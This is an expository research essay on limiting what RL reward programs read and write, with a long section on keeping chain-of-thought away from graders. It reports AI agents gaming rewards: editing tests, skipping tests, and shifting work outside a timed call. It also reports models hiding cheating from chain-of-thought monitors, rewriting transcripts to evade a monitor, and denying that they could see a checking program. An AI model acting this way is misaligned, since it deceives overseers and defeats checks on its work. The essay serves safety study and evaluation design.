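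Practice in 2026 is mixed. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps *Eureka*'s rule almost word for word. *MLREF* (2026) has the model list the available variables before writing any reward code and tells it to "include as many variables as possible", although the finished reward needn't use them all. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt instead gives a short description of the environment with a few named attributes, including the positions of the robot's hand, the object and the goal. *EvoNav* (2026), which generates rewards for robot navigation, makes the code fit a standard interface so that it works with the training procedure. Such an interface would be a natural place to enforce a read list.

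### How reading less can make a reward easier to exploit

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that programs should start with no access because a forgotten grant makes a program fail, and somebody notices. This argument does not hold for a reward that omits a variable nobody thought of, because the program still runs normally but returns a wrong number. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that a designer may neglect to penalise some undesirable change, and that their method, reward machines, does not in general address this.

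Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the problem an exact form. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, such as the intended reward and the observed one. The pair is hackable if the set of possible policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

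In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under one of them doesn't count.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the intended reward is $[1, 1, 1]$. If the observed reward covers only the attic, $[1, 0, 0]$, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, yet the owner prefers the latter. If the observed reward omits only the kitchen, $[1, 1, 0]$, the pair is unhackable, because cleaning one room never scores more than cleaning two. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. A reward of $[1, 1, 1]$ can safely replace intended values of $[1, 1.5, 2]$ but not $[1, 1.5, 3]$, where the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together. Their rule of thumb is that an omission is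 fine if everything omitted matters less, combined, than any single thing included.

This holds only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. Suppose it can also act at random, and compare two policies under $[1, 1, 0]$. The first always cleans only the attic, which scores 1 and is also worth 1 to the owner. The second always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. On average, it scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9 to the owner. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

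Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Expected total reward is a sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Random choice lets the agent adjust these frequencies slightly in every direction the environment allows. Except in those two cases, some small adjustment raises one total and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because small adjustments remain possible. A useful unhackable stand-in always exists for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment.

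This is weaker evidence against small read sets than it might seem, because the theorem applies to any reward that ranks policies imperfectly, including one that reads every relevant variable but gets one weight slightly wrong. The definition is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The cleaning robot in the last example has no reason to neglect the kitchen unless cleaning it uses time or energy that could go to the attic.

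That sort of trade-off makes omissions dangerous. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about rewards that depend on only some of the features the designer cares about. Optimising such a reward can make the intended reward arbitrarily low, under two main assumptions: each further gain in a feature matters less to the designer, and it requires giving up more of the other features. An agent may then keep sacrificing the features the reward omits for ever smaller gains in those it reads. Unlike the general theorem, this result is an objection to leaving relevant variables out.

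### The flipped brick and the timed call

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Stacking earned a reward of 1, and they added smaller rewards to help the agent get that far. The reward for grasping read one variable, the brick's height above the table, and the agent received 0.25 whenever that height was at least 3 cm. The researchers assumed that this was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick." But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the reward by flipping the brick over.

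Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify the measured point as the brick's bottom face, which flipping moves to the top. They suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions need more inputs. But measuring the height of the brick's centre instead might also have stopped this trick without an extra input, since turning a brick over on a table barely moves its centre. So the case supports choosing the right variable at least as much as adding more variables.

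The same experiments showed that adding terms to the reward can make the agent fail. In one case, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before getting the stacking reward. The stacking reward alone did not work at first either, because an agent exploring at random almost never stacked anything and so had nothing to learn from. Popov and colleagues eventually got this simple reward to work by starting each attempt from somewhere along the path of an already trained controller. Every training run then learned the task within a million steps. A designer who wants a small read set can sometimes make the task easier to learn instead of adding terms to the reward.

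Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case in the system card for its language model Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluation scored the model on how much it could speed up the training of another language model, measured by timing one call to the code. The model found a function that ran outside the timed call and moved all the relevant computation there, so that the timed call only had to look up the result. If the timed call originally takes 60 seconds and 59 seconds of its work are moved outside it, the timer shows a 60-fold speed-up, but the whole job still takes 60 seconds.

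This was an evaluation, not training, so the score didn't reinforce the trick. Anthropic also excluded the flagged trials from its final results and had people check the trials with the highest scores. Still, it illustrates what happens when a score measures only part of the time the designer cares about. The obvious fix is to start the clock before any of the agent's code runs, but the clock then also measures things like loading software libraries, which may have nothing to do with the task.

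### Deciding what the task requires

Least authority means access to what the job requires, which isn't the same as the least access possible. For the read set, two questions help to find the line. For each variable the reward omits, do two outcomes that the designer ranks differently now get the same score? For each variable it includes, can the agent move it without doing the task? The three failures look like this:

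| Reward | Omitted variable, and what ties | Included variable, and how the agent can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivery with two propositions | Broken decorations: careful and destructive deliveries both earn 1 | "Coffee": only by fetching it, if the detector works |
| Grasping a brick | Contact with the gripper: a lifted brick and a flipped one both earn 0.25 | Height of the bottom face: by flipping the brick |
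| Speeding up training | Time outside the timed call: a faster job and a rearranged one get the same score | Length of the timed call: by moving work out of it |

A tie often becomes a hack when the worse outcome is easier, though a tie alone doesn't meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hack. Most training methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a delivery that saves two steps by crossing a decoration earns about 23% more discounted reward than the careful one, since $1/0.9^2 \approx 1.23$. So it makes sense to look first for ties where the worse outcome is quicker or takes less effort. Other ties can stay; for example, two programs that differ only in their variable names should get the same score.

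The questions depend on the designer thinking of the right outcomes, and Popov and colleagues evidently hadn't thought of flipping the brick. The agent's own high-scoring attempts are a good source of outcomes to consider. If one looks wrong, the designer can ask which variable distinguishes it from a proper success, and whether the agent could fake that variable too.

Sometimes the reward needs a variable that the agent can change without doing the task. The designer may be able to require a second condition that is harder to fake, or find a better measurement of the same thing. Some proposed rewards read the agent's whole history to resist tampering. If none of these works, the reward must still read the variable, and the designer has to restrict the agent's access to it instead.

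## Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward's inputs

An agent writes its own chain of thought, so the designer can't put it out of the agent's reach and can only restrict the reward's access to it. This restriction made no difference to the grader with 20 tests, which never read the reasoning anyway. AI companies have a stronger reason to impose it on all their graders, and it is the best-documented limit on what their rewards may read.

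OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. One of its initial guidelines for that documentation, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

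This rule is mainly meant to keep the model's reasoning useful to a monitor, a separate program or model that looks for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone.

### Why graded reasoning stops being good evidence

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) explains why a model's reasoning is informative. A model writes its reasoning before it acts, and the reasoning affects its next action. Training reinforces reasoning that tends to lead to high reward. Since the model first learned from human text, that reasoning will probably be in ordinary language. An agent that has just written that it might skip some of the tests is more likely to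 skip them than to fix the code, so anyone who reads that sentence can predict the hack.

Now suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and a monitor finds nothing suspicious in its chain of thought, and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent does | Reward from tests alone | Reward from tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
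| Cheats behind harmless-looking reasoning | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on the tests, the agent gains nothing by hiding its plans, but if the monitor also affects the reward, an agent that cheats gains a full point by hiding them. The agent could also earn that point by fixing the code, but on a hard task cheating may be much easier to learn.

The monitor makes the reward stricter by adding a second condition that the agent has to meet. The drawback is that the only cheating the reward program still rewards is cheating the monitor can't detect. The program has authority to read the reasoning whether it opens the text itself or only receives the monitor's verdict.

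The loss is hard to notice because when a monitor stops raising alarms, the agent may have stopped cheating or merely stopped mentioning it. Baker and colleagues call reasoning faithful with respect to a property of the agent's behaviour if it contains all the information needed to predict that property. For monitoring to work, the reasoning must also be legible, meaning that the monitor can understand it. If a monitor predicts the property accurately, the reasoning is both faithful and legible. If every available monitor fails, the information may be missing or in a form that none of them can read.

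Developers do have reasons to grade the reasoning. Earlier research on process-based supervision, in which the developer scores intermediate steps as well as the result, presented it as a safety measure because it rewards right answers reached for the right reasons. A company that shows the reasoning to users needs that reasoning to comply with its usage policies. Shorter reasoning is also cheaper, although a penalty on length also makes the reward depend on the chain of thought and could lead the model to write down less of its thinking. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by a second model, so that the original reasoning can be left free of training pressure. They see no similarly easy way to replace the gains in capability or cost that come from grading the reasoning, and say developers may have to accept somewhat worse or more expensive models to keep it monitorable.

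### What happened when OpenAI graded the reasoning

Baker and colleagues first measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model on coding tasks, and the researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating in the agent's attempts. The agent had found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. It either exited the program before all the tests had run or raised an exception that made the test framework skip them. Simple text searches could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers had a count to compare the monitors against. The table shows what share of the hacks each monitor caught.

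| What the monitor read | Early exit | Skipped tests | Both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor with access to the reasoning had slightly lower precision (77% against 81%), but the difference means little. The monitors were looking for any misbehaviour, and every alarm about a different hack counted as a false positive.

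For the experiment on grading the reasoning, the researchers used a less advanced agent and deliberately gave it too much access. The agent had to make failing tests pass in a small codebase. It could edit the tests and the test framework, despite instructions not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test with the agent's changes to the tests in place but failed at least one after they undid those changes. This definition missed other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program.

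With a reward based on the tests alone, the agent soon learned to edit the tests and said so openly in its reasoning. Halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. The researchers then trained a second agent whose reward also required this monitor to find no cheating. That agent wrote more correct solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In one attempt, the agent considered sensible ways to fix the code, described which functions it wanted to check, and then changed a test so it would pass.

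Grading the reasoning clearly helped early in training, when the second agent solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated no more. The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter after training, sampling up to 32 solutions until the monitor accepted one. About a quarter of the way into training, the second agent's accepted solutions began to include many more cheats, while the first agent's rate stayed low. Midway through, the first agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries, while the second always produced one. The first agent's failures are inconvenient, but they let the developer see that something is wrong.

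In most real tasks, developers can't stop training before the concealment starts, because they have no independent way to detect the cheating and so can't tell when the model begins to hide it. Baker and colleagues could tell only because they had built tasks that allowed such detection. They conclude that it may be safer not to grade the reasoning at all.

The experiment made concealment easier in one respect, because its monitor did not read the agent's actions, where it would have noticed an edited test. More complicated hacks may also be hard to carry out without reasoning about them in writing. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models can do more without written reasoning.

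Models are still bad at controlling their reasoning on request. OpenAI began reporting a measure of this with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an accompanying study in which reasoning models almost universally failed at this. This is only partly reassuring, because training in Baker and colleagues' experiment reinforced the attempts in which the agent's reasoning looked harmless, even though the agent had no instruction to hide anything.

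A test in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives some idea of how well a good monitor withstands this kind of pressure. The company's training monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for Anthropic to rate them as severe issues. Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, every hack still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against the monitor. That argument is reasonable as long as the monitor's verdicts stay out of the reward.

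### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

The same update, from April 2026, discloses that Anthropic had broken its own rule against training on the reasoning. A technical error in some training environments let the reward code read chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments covered using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

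The 8% figure describes the reward code's access to the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning affected the reward. Some of the code may have received the reasoning and ignored it, for example by comparing only the final answer with a stored one, in which case the reasoning was never in its read set. But some of the reward code consisted of preference models, which are trained to score text roughly as people would. If a preference model receives the reasoning, its score will probably depend on how the reasoning reads. Anthropic accepts that the error would have put some pressure on the reasoning and says it does not know whether the effect on the model was significant.

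Anthropic thinks the error may have somewhat affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep a secret. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error does not explain this rise well on its own, because Anthropic had trained the model's immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, with the same error. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems. So the model probably wasn't hiding information in the exact wording, at least in mathematics, though it could still have left things out of its reasoning.

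Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two earlier incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood Research argues that after the first error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process to prevent the same kind of exposure from happening again.

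Redwood Research's guess, which it labels wild speculation, is that the error happened because many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, the rule depended on every group remembering it. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access fits this case. If the shared training software removed the reasoning before passing anything to the reward code, a group that wanted it would have to ask, and a group that forgot the rule would still comply. Instead, the reward code received the reasoning, everything kept working, and the error affected three models.

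Redwood Research proposes two low-effort checks, one of which is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000, so a reader who knows what to look for would almost certainly find the problem. The earlier error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the chance of finding even one case would be below 1%.

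The second check tests whether the chain of thought is in the reward's read set by changing only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and running the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, it depends on the reasoning. The test can run automatically on every environment, but an unchanged reward proves little, because a different edit might have changed it. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

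### OpenAI's exposure and the search for damage

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. Some of the language models it used as graders could read the reasoning of the models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of attempts). OpenAI found the problem after it built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and ran it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the disclosure.

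It is easy to give a language-model grader the model's reasoning by mistake, because the grader's natural input is the whole transcript, which includes the reasoning unless somebody removes it. Scanning finished runs catches such errors only after training. Using the same system to check each grader before a run starts can prevent them.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability, based mainly on two tests. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no change in the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

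Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. His remaining concern is about what the tests could have missed. Two graders that cannot read the reasoning may disagree about 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so the comparison could not have ruled out an effect on 1% of scores.

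The review gives an example of damage that both tests would miss. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those. During training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The trajectories involved would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently a slip.) The reviewer guesses that the run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case 150 million of them would fall in those trajectories. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

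OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. The experiments did not produce substantial changes, though all but one graded the reasoning in more samples than had been graded for any released model. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Other properties may change faster, including whether a model occasionally mentions a troubling goal. The reviewer puts the chance that the exposure taught the models to suppress such mentions at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, he expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that the model had such goals.

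How convincing this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI, because the company keeps the amount of training a commercial secret and did not publish the evidence behind several of its statements. Redwood Research says the analysis looks very reasonable if one assumes the missing details are favourable, but would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Pressure on the reasoning from graded outputs

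A grader that reads only the final output can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* shows this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one task, the model learned from examples which objects set off a detector and had to say whether a new object would. The reward penalised the word "detector" in the output but never read the reasoning. In some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning as well.

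In a second set of experiments, the model could succeed only by cheating, because the researchers had changed the stored answer in the program that checked its work so that honest answers always failed. The model could open and edit this program. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, and performance did not drop. The model still read the stored value but usually called it the "answer".

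That result could be specific to penalising one phrase, so the researchers also tried a language-model judge. The judge read the model's explanations of its commands, but not the commands or the reasoning, and penalised any sign that the model was reading the checking program. The model came to mention this less in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most attempts, it read the program and claimed in the same turn that it could not see it. It solved 82.6% of the tasks, compared with 93.8% without the penalty.

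The note proposes two mechanisms. The first is that the reasoning and the output come from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. The second comes from the way the reward is applied. Let $r_{task}$ be the reward for solving the task and $r_{out}$ the reward for a clean-looking output. Let $g_{CoT}$ and $g_{out}$ be the changes to the weights that would make the reasoning and the output more likely. In the simple training method used here, the update is

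$$\Delta\theta = (r_{task} + r_{out})(g_{CoT} + g_{out})$$

Neither reward reads the reasoning, but $r_{out}$ still multiplies $g_{CoT}$, so keeping the reasoning out of the reward's inputs doesn't stop training from changing it. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to come before a clean output, training reinforces both.

In the discussion under the note, one reply suggests removing that product:

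$$\Delta\theta = r_{task}\, g_{CoT} + (r_{task} + r_{out})\, g_{out}$$

This addresses the second mechanism but not the shared weights. For those, the researchers tried using one model for the reasoning and another for the output. The separation sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. In the experiments with the judge, it also made training take about 30% longer.

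Critics in the same discussion pointed out that the hack took little or no reasoning, that each experiment used a single task, and that the researchers had designed the reward to encourage concealment. They added that a model this small may barely distinguish its reasoning from its output, so larger models might show less spillover. One critic also suggested that the lower success rate could mean rewards of this kind aren't competitive. One of the researchers replied that in a run four times as long, the model solved 87% of the tasks and mentioned the checking program in its reasoning even less. The experiments show that spillover can happen, but they provide little evidence of how large it would be in a frontier model.

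In Redwood Research's article on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to pressure from ordinary training, because the models do not clearly separate the reasoning field from the output. Redwood suspects that this pressure matters more at Anthropic than the accidental exposures. The review of OpenAI's disclosure adds that companies train new models partly on text from old ones, which could pass on reasoning habits that earlier pressure had distorted. It warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning, since that may not be enough. But doing so takes only a few weeks of work, a small burden compared with the concealment that Baker and colleagues produced by grading the reasoning directly.

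Other parts of training may also affect whether a model's reasoning is faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. The model's reasoning was faithful in the run without the penalty but did not match its actions in the run with it. A KL penalty normally covers every word the model writes, including its reasoning, so it can put pressure on the chain of thought even when no grader reads it. But they compared only two runs, so the difference may have had another cause.

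OpenAI's September guidelines may themselves add some pressure. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also tells developers in them to adjust graders to penalise attempts to hack the training environment. Under the rule on reasoning, those graders have to judge by actions and outputs. The risk of spillover is probably greatest when a grader penalises the model's account of its actions, as the judge in the Qwen experiment did, because the model can then improve its score by changing only that account. The model has less to gain from changing its account if the grader reads the commands themselves.

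The rule cannot guarantee that the reasoning stays informative, so developers also have to measure whether it does. OpenAI's monitorability study found that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully, though this overall result could hide a decline on tasks that need little written reasoning. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. By December, OpenAI was proposing monitorability as the main criterion for letting models past the first of a series of shared capability limits, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's stated reason was that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

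## Limiting what the reward program may change

Removing the chain of thought from a grader's inputs limits what the reward program reads. Least authority also limits what it writes. The grader with 20 tests, for example, may write only its score. The strictest version of this rule requires the program to be pure, meaning it always returns the same number for the same inputs and changes nothing else.

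### What purity requires

Let $x$ be the inputs that the designer has declared and $s$ the state of everything else on the machine. A run produces a number and leaves the machine in some state, possibly a new one. The program is pure if there is a function $f$ such that, for every $x$ and $s$,

$$\text{run}(x, s) = (f(x),\ s)$$

A pure reward program returns a number that depends only on its declared inputs, so a program that reads the clock without declaring it is not pure. A pure program also changes nothing outside itself, which means its write set is empty. It may still use working memory during a run if nothing in that memory survives the run.

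Purity also makes other checks on a reward more reliable. For example, changing one variable and grading again is a fair test only if the first run did not affect the second. A pure program can also grade attempts in any order, on many machines at once, or again later if somebody disputes a score.

Software engineers have a similar rule for checks that run inside a program. The documentation for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against written specifications, requires that methods used in a specification not change the program's state or depend on random events or the clock. Otherwise, as Cok and Leavens (2008) point out, the checks could change the program's results and make debugging much harder. They also found that the strict rule caused serious problems in practice. For example, it forbids a method from storing its result to avoid computing it twice, even if no caller can detect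 the change. A looser standard, observational purity, allows such hidden changes and is probably strict enough for rewards too.

The grader with 20 tests can't be entirely pure, because it has to run the submitted program and time it. But a designer can split it into a runner and a pure function. The runner executes the submission in a sandbox and records the 20 outputs and running times. The pure function then compares that record with the expected outputs and the time limit, so the same record always gets the same score. The runner still needs its own restrictions.

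### How reward code departs from purity

Some reward programs change the state they measure. Suppose a reward for stacking blocks tests whether the tower is stable by nudging it and running the simulator for ten more steps. Unless the program restores the simulator afterwards, the agent's next action starts with a tower that the reward program has moved. If an engineer calls the reward one extra time to draw a graph, that call also changes the training. If another part of the reward measures the tower's height, that measurement depends on whether it is taken before or after the nudge.

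Random numbers can cause a similar problem. A computer usually produces them with a generator whose internal state changes with every draw. If a grader picks 5 of its 20 tests using the same generator that sets up the agent's tasks, each call to the grader changes the tasks that follow. Two training runs with the same seed will diverge once one of them grades an extra attempt. An agent that can reset the shared generator could also influence which tests the grader picks. Passing the grader its own seed as an input avoids both problems.

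The main risk of files that the grader leaves behind is that they may reveal the answers. Some are easy to overlook. For example, when Python imports a test file, it normally saves a compiled copy in `__pycache__`, and that copy remains after the test file is deleted. If the agent gets another turn in the same container, or a later attempt reuses the container, the agent may be able to recover the expected outputs from that copy.

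A language-model judge with tools can cause all of these problems. If it searches the web, it may score the same answer differently next week because a page has changed. If it has a shell, it can edit files. It also reads text written by the agent, which may contain instructions to the judge. A judge that follows them becomes a confused deputy and might copy the answer key to a file the agent can open. Without tools, the judge can still be fooled, as the one in Gaia2 was, but the only damage is a wrong score. If the judge needs facts from the web, a separate program can fetch the pages beforehand and store them with the attempt. Most judges also choose their words partly at random, so unless the system fixes the seed, the same attempt can get different scores on different runs, and only the probabilities of those scores can stay the same.

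| Departure | What it breaks | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the simulator | Order of evaluation | Replay the same actions with and without reward calls and compare the states |
| Keeping a running average | Reproducibility and order of evaluation | Grade the same attempts in two different orders |
| Keeping a faulty cache | Reproducibility | Clear the cache and grade again |
| Sharing a random generator | Reproducibility | Compare the generator's state before and after a call |
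| Leaving files or logs | Secrecy of the answers | Put a unique random string among the expected outputs and search for it wherever the agent can read |
| Giving a judge tools | Potentially all three | Log its tool calls, then grade again with tools and network off |

The first check is Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference turned into a test, with the reward program's actions as the ones to delete.

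### A running average that gives one state two rewards

Developers often rescale rewards to keep them in a convenient range. Suppose the reward program subtracts the average of all earlier raw scores from each new one. The first three attempts score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the fourth passes 17 of the 20 tests. The next four score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00. The ninth attempt is an exact copy of the fourth.

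| Attempt | Raw score | Average of earlier scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Ninth | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The same program gets 0.55 the first time and 0.15 the second. Nobody can reproduce either number without the full list of earlier scores in their original order.

A running average can even reward failure. Suppose an agent takes three steps, can earn a raw score of 1 at each, and the average restarts from 0 at the beginning of the episode. If the agent succeeds every time, its rewards are 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 1. If it deliberately fails the first step, its rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Over $n$ steps, giving up one point at the start changes the total by

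$$-1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

which is positive from three steps onwards. The effect is much weaker if the average already includes a long history, because one bad step then barely moves it.

The reward program can instead return the raw score and leave the subtraction to the training code. That makes the raw score reproducible, but if the training code subtracts the same average, the agent still has an incentive to fail. Fixing the average before each episode removes that incentive, at least when the number of steps is also fixed, because the same total is then subtracted whatever the agent does.

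### How a language can guarantee purity

The checks in the table cover only the runs that somebody tries. A programming language can rule out side effects in every run by removing the features that cause them. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) presents a subset of Java that follows the object-capability model, in which code can affect only what it holds a reference to. A verifier rejects any source file that uses a forbidden feature.

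| What Joe-E removes | What the feature would allow |
|---|---|
| Global variables that can change | Keeping memory between calls, or passing it secretly to other code |
| Library calls that open a resource by name | Reaching files or the network without a capability |
| New native methods, which run code outside Java | Ignoring all of Java's rules |
| Reflection that overrides privacy | Reading or changing another object's private data |
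| Exceptions that carry changeable objects | Passing a capability to a caller that shouldn't have it |
| Catching errors such as running out of memory, and `finally` blocks | Exploiting objects that a failure left half-changed |
| Custom finalizers, which run when Java discards an object | Getting hold of an object whose construction failed |

Finifter, Mettler, Sastry and Wagner used this language in *Verifiable Functional Purity in Java* (2008) to check that methods are pure, meaning deterministic and free of side effects. According to Mettler and colleagues' summary, the approach takes an object-capability language and also removes sources of nondeterminism, so that a method's purity follows from the types of its arguments.

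An argument is immutable if neither it nor anything it refers to can ever change. A method whose arguments are all immutable, including the object it belongs to, can reach only those arguments, the global constants and any new objects it creates. It cannot change the arguments or the constants, and no other code can reach the new objects until the method returns. It has no reference to a file, a network connection or a clock, so it cannot use one. The same arguments must therefore always give the same result.

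Once the verifier has accepted the code, a reviewer can therefore confirm that a method is pure by reading its first line. Mettler and colleagues describe an image viewer that runs decoders written by strangers. Each decoder must be immutable, and it takes bytes and returns a picture. It cannot keep data from one image while decoding the next, and the worst a malicious decoder can do is produce the wrong picture. A reward program could similarly take the recorded and expected outputs and return a number. It would need Joe-E's read-only arrays, because code that receives an ordinary Java array can overwrite its contents.

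Finifter and colleagues showed that the method works on programs of a useful size by converting an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines to Joe-E. Waterken, a web server written mostly in Joe-E, uses determinism to decide when a stored response is still valid. It labels each response with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the application's code and all the state that the request read. If the hash is the same, the response must be too. A grader could cache scores in the same way, using a hash of its own code, the submission and the tests. If it looked up scores by file name instead, it could return an old score after the agent had edited the file.

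The hardest part is deciding which library functions are safe. In Java, a file object has a method that returns the folder containing the file, so access to one file can lead to the whole disk. A review of an earlier capability language found that its designers had allowed some unsafe methods by mistake. Mettler and colleagues call this selection process a substantial weakness of their approach. Joe-E also doesn't limit computing time, so a pure grader can still run forever unless something outside stops it.

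Most existing code assumes ambient authority. *Gradient* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Ghosn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a standard Java logging library, which a program can start without passing it anything. A capability version would have to request access to the file system, the network and a function that runs arbitrary code. The paper's system lets developers convert a program one component at a time and restricts the unconverted parts at run time. Reward code that depends on large scientific libraries would probably need something similar.

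### A proof that code without a capability has no effects

Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, prove a general form of this guarantee. Their simplest language has one capability, `out`, which prints text. The prover chooses which capabilities the code may hold, written $\rho$, and which effects are acceptable, written $\mu$. Let $e$ be a piece of code that uses only the variables in a list $\Gamma$, and let $\gamma$ fill those variables with acceptable values. Then

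$$\Gamma \vdash e \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(e) \in \mathcal{E}[\mu\,\mathrm{Val}_{\mu,\rho}]$$

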